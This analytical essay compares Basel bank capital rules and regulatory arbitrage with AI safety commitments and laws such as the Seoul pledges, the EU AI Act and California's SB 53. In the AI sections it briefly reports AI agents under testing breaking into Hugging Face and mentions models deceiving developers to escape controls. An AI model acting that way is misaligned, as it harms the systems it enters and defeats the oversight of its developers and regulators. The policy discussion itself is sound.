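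Japan won one large concession. Its banks owned shares in other companies that had risen greatly in value, and they wanted to count 70% of these paper gains as capital. American and British officials objected that share prices were too volatile. In September 1987 the three countries settled on 45%, roughly what the banks would have kept after tax. The committee approved the accord, later known as Basel I, in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach capital of 8% of their risk-weighted assets, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. The 8% was about what relatively well-capitalized banks already had and did not come from an economic calculation.

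The concession soon weakened the Japanese banks. Suppose a bank had paid 10 for shares that were now worth 50. Its gain was 40, of which 18 counted as capital. If the shares fell by half, to 25, only 6.75 would count, so the bank would lose more than 60% of that capital. The Japanese stock market fell by about half between the end of 1989 and the early 1990s. Salomon Brothers estimated in 1991 that the large city banks' capital ratios would average 8.4% with the Nikkei share index at 24,500, but 7.4% with it at 18,500.

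Japanese bankers then asked for easier terms. The ministry refused, and one senior official argued that leniency would cause an international crisis of confidence in Japan's banks. In 1992 Japan put the capital requirement into law for the first time. A public standard that foreigners could check was harder to abandon than a domestic one, though it did not make Japanese banks sound.

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee. The average capital ratio of major banks in the G10, the group of rich countries behind the Basel accord, rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It rose most in countries that had started near or below the accord's 8% minimum, as one would expect if the minimum forced weak banks to improve. But investors may also have demanded more capital, partly because the accord made banks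 easier to compare, and the review could not separate the two effects. It also found no persuasive evidence that the accord had made competition between countries much more equal, since differences in accounting and in the cost of capital probably mattered more.

### How the shared minimum became too weak

Basel I was easy to exploit. A loan of 100 to a company required capital of 8, whether the company was sound or struggling. Struggling companies paid more interest, so a bank short of capital had a reason to lend to them instead. A bank could also sell its safest loans through securitization and keep the riskier ones, which required just as much capital per loan. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitized loans outstanding, not counting mortgages. Jackson and colleagues concluded that such techniques were starting to make some banks' capital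 ratios meaningless.

Basel II, published in 2004, was meant to fix this by linking capital more closely to risk. Large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. The bank's supervisor had to approve the models, but a big bank might have more than a hundred of them, with thousands of settings.

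American regulators tested the proposed Basel II capital rules on 26 institutions before adopting them. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reported that minimum required capital would fall by 15.5% overall and by 26% at the median institution. It would fall by 74% for home-equity credit lines and by 61% for other home mortgages. The regulators noted that good economic conditions had lowered the capital estimates and that many banks' systems were unfinished. Still, the FDIC told Congress that all the agencies found the results unacceptable, partly because banks had assigned very different amounts of capital to what looked like the same risk.

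The regulators responded by proposing temporary limits on how far requirements could fall, and kept the American limit on simple leverage. The GAO reported worries that the new rules would affect competition between large American banks and foreign ones, and between large and small banks at home. An international test predicted a smaller fall in requirements, averaging 6.8% for the largest banks in the G10, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication.

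Germany later provided a good test of whether banks' models could be trusted. German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company might therefore borrow from two large banks, only one of which could lower its capital requirement by reporting that the company was safe. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year.

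*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates of default risk for loans to the same company in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. The banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, which suggests they knew the loans were no safer. If requirements had reflected actual defaults, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

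Behn and colleagues found no sudden drop in a bank's estimate for an existing customer when a loan moved to the new system. The problem was concentrated in new loans. The models therefore probably became less accurate once banks gained from errors in one direction, rather than banks simply lowering their estimates for existing loans. The researchers also note that the reform may have had benefits they did not measure, such as more lending to safe companies.

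The models also gave countries a new way to compete. A supervisor could apply the agreed 8% and still favor its own banks by approving generous models. Foreign regulators could check the percentage much more easily than thousands of model settings.

However, Basel II's models can explain only part of the crisis, because European banks were just starting to use the new system in 2007 and most large American banks were still under Basel I. A more basic weakness was that little of the required 8% had to be able to absorb losses while a bank stayed open. Up to half could be long-term debt and similar funding that absorbed losses only after a bank failed, and half of the rest could be preference shares and similar instruments. That left a minimum of 2% in common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with an average risk weight of 50% therefore needed common equity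 equal to only 1% of its assets.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) called the capital rules "severely deficient" in its report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The FSA estimated that under the stricter definition of capital adopted after the crisis, the bank's capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2%, while its British peers, which were subject to the same international standard, averaged 5.7%.

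The main limitation of a common floor is that it doesn't tell countries what the minimum should be, even though it stops them from undercutting each other below the agreed level. The FSA admitted that regulators around the world had believed these rules were sophisticated and appropriate. When every regulator makes the same mistake, an agreement spreads it and leaves no stricter country to show that another approach would work better. A shared rule can also make a weak requirement easier to defend, since a supervisor can say that everyone else uses it.

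### What Basel III raised

In September 2010 the committee's governing body agreed on much higher requirements (BIS, *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital standards*, 2010). The figures below are percentages of risk-weighted assets, except for the leverage ratio.

| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 2% | 4.5%, plus a 2.5% buffer |
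| All capital that absorbs losses before a bank fails | 4% | 6%, plus the buffer |
| Total capital | 8% | 8%, plus the buffer |
| Capital as a share of all assets, ignoring risk | No requirement | 3% |

Total minimum capital stayed at 8%, so comparing only this figure would miss the largest improvement. The new system also requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The largest international banks need even more common equity, which brings the common equity requirement for a bank like the Royal Bank of Scotland to 9.5%.

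A bank may use up its 2.5% capital buffer in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses. According to the BIS, the buffer is partly a response to competition among banks. During the crisis, some banks kept paying high dividends and bonuses even as their capital ran down. A bank that cut its dividend first might have looked weaker than its rivals, whereas a common rule makes the cut automatic.

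In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. A lenient supervisor can therefore lower its banks' requirements by less than before.

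### Fewer ways to change supervisors

A common minimum standard does little about rivalry between agencies in the same country that apply the same rules with different rigor. The American agencies addressed that problem through their joint council, the FFIEC, in the *Statement on Regulatory Conversions* (July 2009). They agreed not to consider a bank's request to switch supervisors if it faced serious enforcement action. A bank's rating and any outstanding orders should follow it to the new supervisor, so a troubled bank gains much less from switching. Before accepting a bank, the new supervisor should ask the old one about its plans for that bank.

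The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put part of this into law. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains that a bank generally cannot change its charter while it is under a formal order or a written agreement about a significant problem. An exception is possible only if the agency behind the order does not object, so the supervisor the bank wants to leave can block the change.

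Colonial Bank's case shows why the FFIEC's 2009 statement still matters. When Colonial left national supervision in 2008, its examiners were preparing to lower its rating. The law bans switching supervisors only once an order or agreement exists, so a bank that moved quickly might escape the ban. The statement also covers downgrades and enforcement that the current supervisor is still planning, but it is guidance and depends on the new supervisor's willingness to follow it. Rezende's data end in 2012, too early to show whether the limits stopped new supervisors from being lenient.

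Dodd-Frank also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and divided its work among the remaining agencies. That gave lenders one fewer supervisor to choose from, but the Comptroller's office still depends on fees from the banks it supervises.

The act also narrowed preemption. Federal law now generally overrides a state consumer law only if the state law discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers, and banks' subsidiaries no longer share the exemption. But the Comptroller's office kept most of its 2004 rule, so less changed than the act's wording suggests. The act's mortgage rules may matter more. They require lenders to check that borrowers can repay, and they limit prepayment penalties. Because these rules apply whatever charter a lender has, it can't avoid them by changing supervisors.

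### Rules and supervisors that cross borders

Another approach is to apply the rules of the country where a bank lends. Basel III does this with an extra capital buffer of up to 2.5%, which a country can impose during a lending boom. Foreign banks must also meet it on their loans in that country. If a bank makes 60% of its loans in a country with a 2% buffer and the rest in countries with none, its extra requirement is 1.2%, wherever it has its headquarters.

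Supervisors in different countries also agree to share information and coordinate their work, but this can push risk into countries outside the agreement. For example, if French and Polish supervisors start to cooperate, a French bank with subsidiaries in Poland and Brazil can no longer hide risks as easily in Poland, so it may take more of them in Brazil.

In their strictest test, economists who followed 113 banking groups from 1995 to 2013 compared subsidiaries in the same country whose parent banks also shared a home country, but whose groups otherwise operated in different places. Two Brazilian subsidiaries of French banks, for example, would both be affected by a boom in Brazil or a new law in France, so neither event could explain a difference between them. When cooperation between regulators covered more of the rest of a group, lending by the subsidiary left out rose by about 20% for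 a typical increase in coverage. The subsidiary funded the extra loans with debt, and the loans were neither safer nor more profitable. Groups were also more likely to book large loans through subsidiaries that cooperation did not cover, especially loans to risky borrowers.

Earlier work by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner found that cooperation made smaller international banks safer but not the largest ones, which have more places to move risk. Two countries can therefore benefit from an agreement at a third country's expense. The data end before the European Central Bank began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014, so they can't show how well a single supervisor with full powers prevents banks from moving risk to other countries.

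The Basel Committee also checks whether its members have put the agreed rules into national law. By 2016 it had reviewed the risk-based capital rules of every member, and many countries improved their rules during the reviews, according to the BIS. But the committee can't punish a member. It judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014, and the EU kept some of the departures anyway. Peer review works mainly by letting other governments and investors see which members fall below the standard.

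### Standards above the minimum

Basel's requirements are minimums, and some countries have long gone further. British and American supervisors set higher ratios for individual banks in the 1990s, as Jackson and colleagues note. After 2008, some countries also wrote higher requirements into their general rules. American regulators welcomed Basel III but wanted tougher standards for large, interconnected banks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Basel III Capital Standards Are Announced*. They later set a leverage requirement of 5% for the biggest banking groups, above Basel's 3%. Switzerland planned for its two largest banks to have total capital of about 19% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 10.5% under Basel III.

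An editorial in the trade publication GlobalCapital called this a race to the top. It argued that the United States, Britain and Switzerland set their own stricter rules because other countries would not agree to equally tough ones. It also warned that when one country insists on stricter rules, others can more easily ask for exemptions, such as China's on certain debt requirements and Europe's on covered bonds.

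These decisions show that competition does not have to lower standards. All three countries were major financial centers with much to lose if banks left, but they had also just paid for enormous bank rescues. In the model of growth-minded regulators, how far regulators relax standards depends on how much harm they think a bank failure would do, and in 2010 regulators did not think the harm was small. The common floor probably helped too, because it limited how far a rival could undercut them. If fear of another crisis was the main reason for the higher standards, those standards should weaken as memories of the last crisis fade.

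Higher capital did not always keep a bank safe. Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, met its capital requirements in 2023 but still needed an emergency takeover when customers withdrew their money.

### Pressure to relax again

In 2023 Britain gave its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a secondary goal of promoting growth and the competitiveness of British finance. The authority may pursue this goal only where it is compatible with the safety of financial firms. According to Cañón Salazar and colleagues, by July 2024 the authority had reported simpler risk calculations, more leniency on banks' internal models, an easier approach to foreign branches and the end of a cap on bankers' bonuses.

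Some of these changes can be defended on safety grounds. Regulators said that the bonus cap had led banks to raise fixed salaries, which are harder to cut in a bad year. Other changes are more worrying. The authority planned to shorten the time bankers must wait for their bonuses, although the FSA's chairman had suggested in 2011 that longer waits would make them more careful. The German evidence is also a reason to worry about leniency on internal models.

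The final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017 as a common floor, show more directly how governments delay while they wait to see whether others will act. American regulators proposed their version in 2023, which would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. After strong opposition from banks, they outlined a milder version in 2024, but they adopted neither before the change of administration in January 2025. That month Britain postponed its own version until January 2027, citing growth, competitiveness and uncertainty about American plans. The European Union applied most of the rules in 2025 but delayed the part on trading risks so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage.

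The United States has also reduced supervision itself. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a presentation for a conference held with a banking industry group, sets out the changes and the arguments for them:

| Change | Case for it | Concern from research |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on financial figures, less on management and controls | More consistent and less subjective | Poor management often shows up before losses do |
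| Fewer examinations that compare several banks at once | Less duplication | Comparisons reveal outliers and shared problems early |
| A higher bar for formal criticism | Attention goes to serious financial risks | Late action makes failures more costly |
| Fewer staff | Lower costs and clearer priorities | Good judgment depends on experienced examiners |

Columbia SIPA does not treat stricter supervision as always better, since early intervention can also reduce lending. But cuts in supervision would be hard to prevent with any common floor. A country can keep every Basel percentage in place while its examiners check the figures less closely, as happened under light-touch regulation before 2008.

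Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*, reports that more banks are again considering changing charters now that regulation is lighter. A lawyer who advises them sees about as many state banks considering national charters as national banks considering state ones, and says that few banks regard one regulator as simply better. Some have ordinary business reasons, such as Ponce Financial Group in New York, which gave up its thrift charter because state law stopped thrifts from taking deposits from city governments.

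Other banks want to escape particular state laws. Colorado passed a law in 2023 that would apply its interest-rate caps to loans made there by banks chartered by other states, and Oregon's legislature passed a similar bill in March 2026. A national charter avoids these caps, and a consultant told Alix that this gives consumer lenders "a very significant incentive" to choose one. The limits adopted after the crisis apply only to troubled banks, so a healthy lender can still pick the charter with the more convenient rules.

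Competition in laxity is limited partly because bankers do not expect the present leniency to last. Carlos Naudon, Ponce's chief executive, told Alix that he would not change charters just because federal regulators had become friendlier, since a bank may have to keep its new charter after they become strict again.

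## Agreements and laws meant to keep AI developers from undercutting one another

The Basel accord gave every bank supervisor the same ratio to check. AI developers have had shared commitments since 2024 and legal duties since 2025, but none of these includes a comparable number. Most require a developer to write its own safety rules and publish them or show them to officials. How well this prevents undercutting depends on how demanding those rules are and on what happens to a developer that breaks them.

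### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had accepted voluntary commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more companies joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

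Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

That would be a large safety margin, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. A signatory must explain how outsiders help to check its work, "if at all". It may also change its approach if it explains why in public.

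METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories that have published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM and Samsung have published something narrower and six have published nothing. All three Chinese signatories were among those eight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

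The pledge still seems to have had some effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The other nine of the 12 frameworks came afterward. More than half of the 12 appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In the 2026 index of nine developers, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories had. The companies that signed may have been the ones most willing to publish anyway, and some may have been preparing for laws in Europe and California. But the pledge set a fixed deadline for publishing a document, so outsiders could easily see who was late.

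All 12 safety frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

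These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful developer with a vague document would score poorly. But vagueness is a serious fault in a shared minimum standard, because nobody can tell when a company fails to meet it.

The pledge to pause alone would cost a developer the most, and it has held up worst. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute. A study of earlier voluntary pledges, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that companies did most on watermarks and similar labels for AI content, and least on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Customers can see a watermark, but good security is expensive and mostly invisible, so some of the gap may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

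### What rivals may agree among themselves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 under which members share information about security flaws, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members or what they had shared. Members can warn one another quickly under the agreement, but it doesn't set minimum safeguards.

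Competition law is probably one reason for its narrow scope. If rivals agreed to delay releases or limit computing power, they would restrict what customers can buy, much as a cartel does. Courts don't automatically accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding would lead to unsafe work. Warning a competitor about a security flaw is much easier to defend.

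The legal risk matters more now that developers are discussing a joint pause. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. All of them would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

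These companies are in much the same position as the two governments in the earlier example with eight mobile firms, where each government did best by copying the other. They need someone to organize the first step, and a government can do that with less legal risk than the companies can, because a law that binds every developer is not an agreement among competitors.

### The European Union's rules

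The EU's AI Act, which binds anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe, requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began on August 2, 2025.

Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but the law applies whether or not a company signs. The Commission promised signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

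Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral accepted the whole code, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government had accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

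For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027, but developers replace their models so often that this exemption matters little.

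The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, so their developers can't look for a lenient member state the way American banks could look for a lenient agency. The EU's rules for other AI systems depend partly on national authorities. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission about their central contact point, which was due by August 2025.

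The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the information they had volunteered was not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These checks were real, but they came after the incidents. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

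Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and the Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on sale. If that exemption applies, the EU's minimum standards don't cover some of the most capable models during that testing. In late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

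### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, where the EU's rules are weakest. New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 2027. It gives oversight to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks.

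| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Penalties available from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

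The American fines are small. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. If skipping a test let it release a model a week earlier, the fine alone would not deter it, though a public finding that it broke the law might. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a developer breaking its own framework. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can hardly violate it.

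The reporting duty has a similar weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute, both states count four kinds of event as critical incidents. Theft of a model and loss of control over one count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless a test was designed to provoke this. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify. A bank supervisor who heard about failures but not near failures would have little chance to prevent the next failure.

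In February 2026 Anthropic published a document on how it will identify incidents and report them under the California and EU rules, which is some evidence of compliance. But OpenAI told the institute in its 2026 survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. The law applies to OpenAI regardless, but a company without such a policy is more likely to miss a 15-day deadline.

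### Did the laws change what developers published?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that 12 frameworks had been published by May 2025. The number was still about 12 that November, three months after the EU's duties began. The 2026 index found none from Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The voluntary pledge therefore seems to have led more companies to publish than the EU law did. But the EU requires developers to give their frameworks to the AI Office, not to the public, so some of the law's effect may not be visible.

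The laws probably did change what the frameworks cover. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. These additions closely match the new requirements, since the EU's rules cover manipulation and loss of control, and California's law covers internal use. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind might have made its changes anyway as its models became more capable. No similar developer was exempt from the laws, so there is no comparison group like the one Di Maggio and his colleagues had.

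Over roughly the same period, developers weakened their promises to pause, which neither law requires. They wrote more about their safety margins while giving up one of them, much as banks under Basel I maintained their capital ratios while moving into riskier loans.

California's approach may even encourage companies to promise less, because the state fines them for breaking their own promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The fine was probably too small to be the reason, and Anthropic gave several others. But the incentive would grow if California raised the fine without setting a minimum for what a framework must promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from before 2026 and five since, so outsiders checking whether the company kept its word must first work out which version applied.

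### Government institutes and the Manchester Compact

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, after hosting the first AI summit in 2023. Several other governments created similar bodies, and the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration supported a network of them. China did not sign. A larger group of 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government.

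The institutes can make test results comparable between countries, much as Basel made definitions of capital comparable. But the network has no power over developers, and its members generally test unreleased models only when a developer gives them access. Four developers promised such access at the 2023 summit. By late April 2024, three had yet to provide it to the British institute, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British institute has since tested models from several companies, but it still can't insist on testing all of them.

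Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would go further. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

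Governments could fairly easily turn two of these into measurable minimum standards by agreeing on a deadline for reporting incidents and a minimum period of access for outside testers before release. The first aim is much harder. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If governments required something no developer can deliver, they would have to ignore violations or weaken the rule, as China did when it dropped its demand that AI output be true and accurate.

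The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain hopes for an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement would cover nearly all the main competitors, but it would need the consent of an American president who has warned against robust regulation. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

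Another approach would follow Basel I, which grew out of a joint proposal by two countries whose markets Japanese banks needed. Europe and Britain could likewise require AI developers to pass common tests before selling there. The pressure would be weaker, though, because most leading developers are American and the US government could retaliate on their behalf.

### Lawsuits, insurers and large customers

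Families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies over deaths that they say chatbots encouraged. In December 2025, after such suits had begun, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its published rules for how its models should behave, which is some sign of a change in conduct. Regulators and the press were also pressing OpenAI then, so the suits may have been only part of the reason.

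Courts work best when the victim and the cause are easy to identify, and are less useful against a rare disaster. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $100 billion, so the threat of liability would reflect only a tenth of the harm. The same limited liability leads bank shareholders to accept thin capital.

Insurance could make some of this risk visible earlier. An insurer that charged careful developers less would reward a safety margin every year, before any loss. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and nobody has such records for catastrophic AI failures. Insurers also cap what they pay, so the largest losses would still fall on other people.

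Large customers could demand better safeguards, but in the clearest recent case, the American defense department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic gave up the contract because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Customers push for the protections they want for themselves, which may not protect anyone else.

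### Measured against the bank rules

The table compares these arrangements on four features that mattered in banking.

| | Measurable floor | Covers the main competitors | Exits closed | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Only the duty to publish | Not DeepSeek or Alibaba | No | None required |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Members only | No | None |
| EU rules | Deadlines and documents, no maximum risk | All who sell in Europe | Mostly, except for unreleased models | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
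| California and New York | Deadlines and publication | Large developers | Mostly, unless federal law overrides them | Officials receive reports |
| Institute network | No | No Chinese member | No | By permission |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet | Yes, if the G20 agrees | Not yet known | Proposed |

The EU's rules come closest to bank regulation, mainly because officials can inspect a model and take it off the market. But even these rules don't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

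A minimum standard like this can make developers seem safer than they are. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, yet it had the lowest safety score of the nine developers in the 2026 index, below Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code. The index used evidence only up to June 2026, before the EU could fine anyone, so it shows little about what enforcement might achieve, but it does suggest that a signature is poor evidence of safety. Britain's supervisors made a related mistake before 2008, when they took compliance with weak capital rules as a sign that a bank was sound.

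A weak minimum standard can still be worth having if governments can raise it later, as they did with Basel III. Disclosure rules may also be less misleading than a weak limit on risk, since a company can publish its tests without having passed them. A weak standard is more dangerous when companies that sign up to it are supervised less closely. The Commission does this for companies that follow the EU code, so it needs the code to be demanding.

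Common rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because compliance costs are harder for small firms to bear. California avoids most of this problem by requiring safety frameworks only from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents and publish a more limited report when they release a new frontier model. The exemption creates a risk, because a small company that found a cheap way to train a very capable model would not have to publish a framework.

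The objection is stronger when incumbents help write the rules. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump it was flawed. Large companies might support such a body to keep out newcomers, or because they fear one another's carelessness. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a federal agency. An AI body without such laws or oversight would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum.

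Some states are moving toward outside checks instead. A new Illinois law will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one, just as a strict bank agency could lose banks and the fees they paid. The states could reduce that risk by assigning auditors, or by adapting the American bank agencies' rule that a bank keeps its rating and outstanding orders when it changes supervisors.
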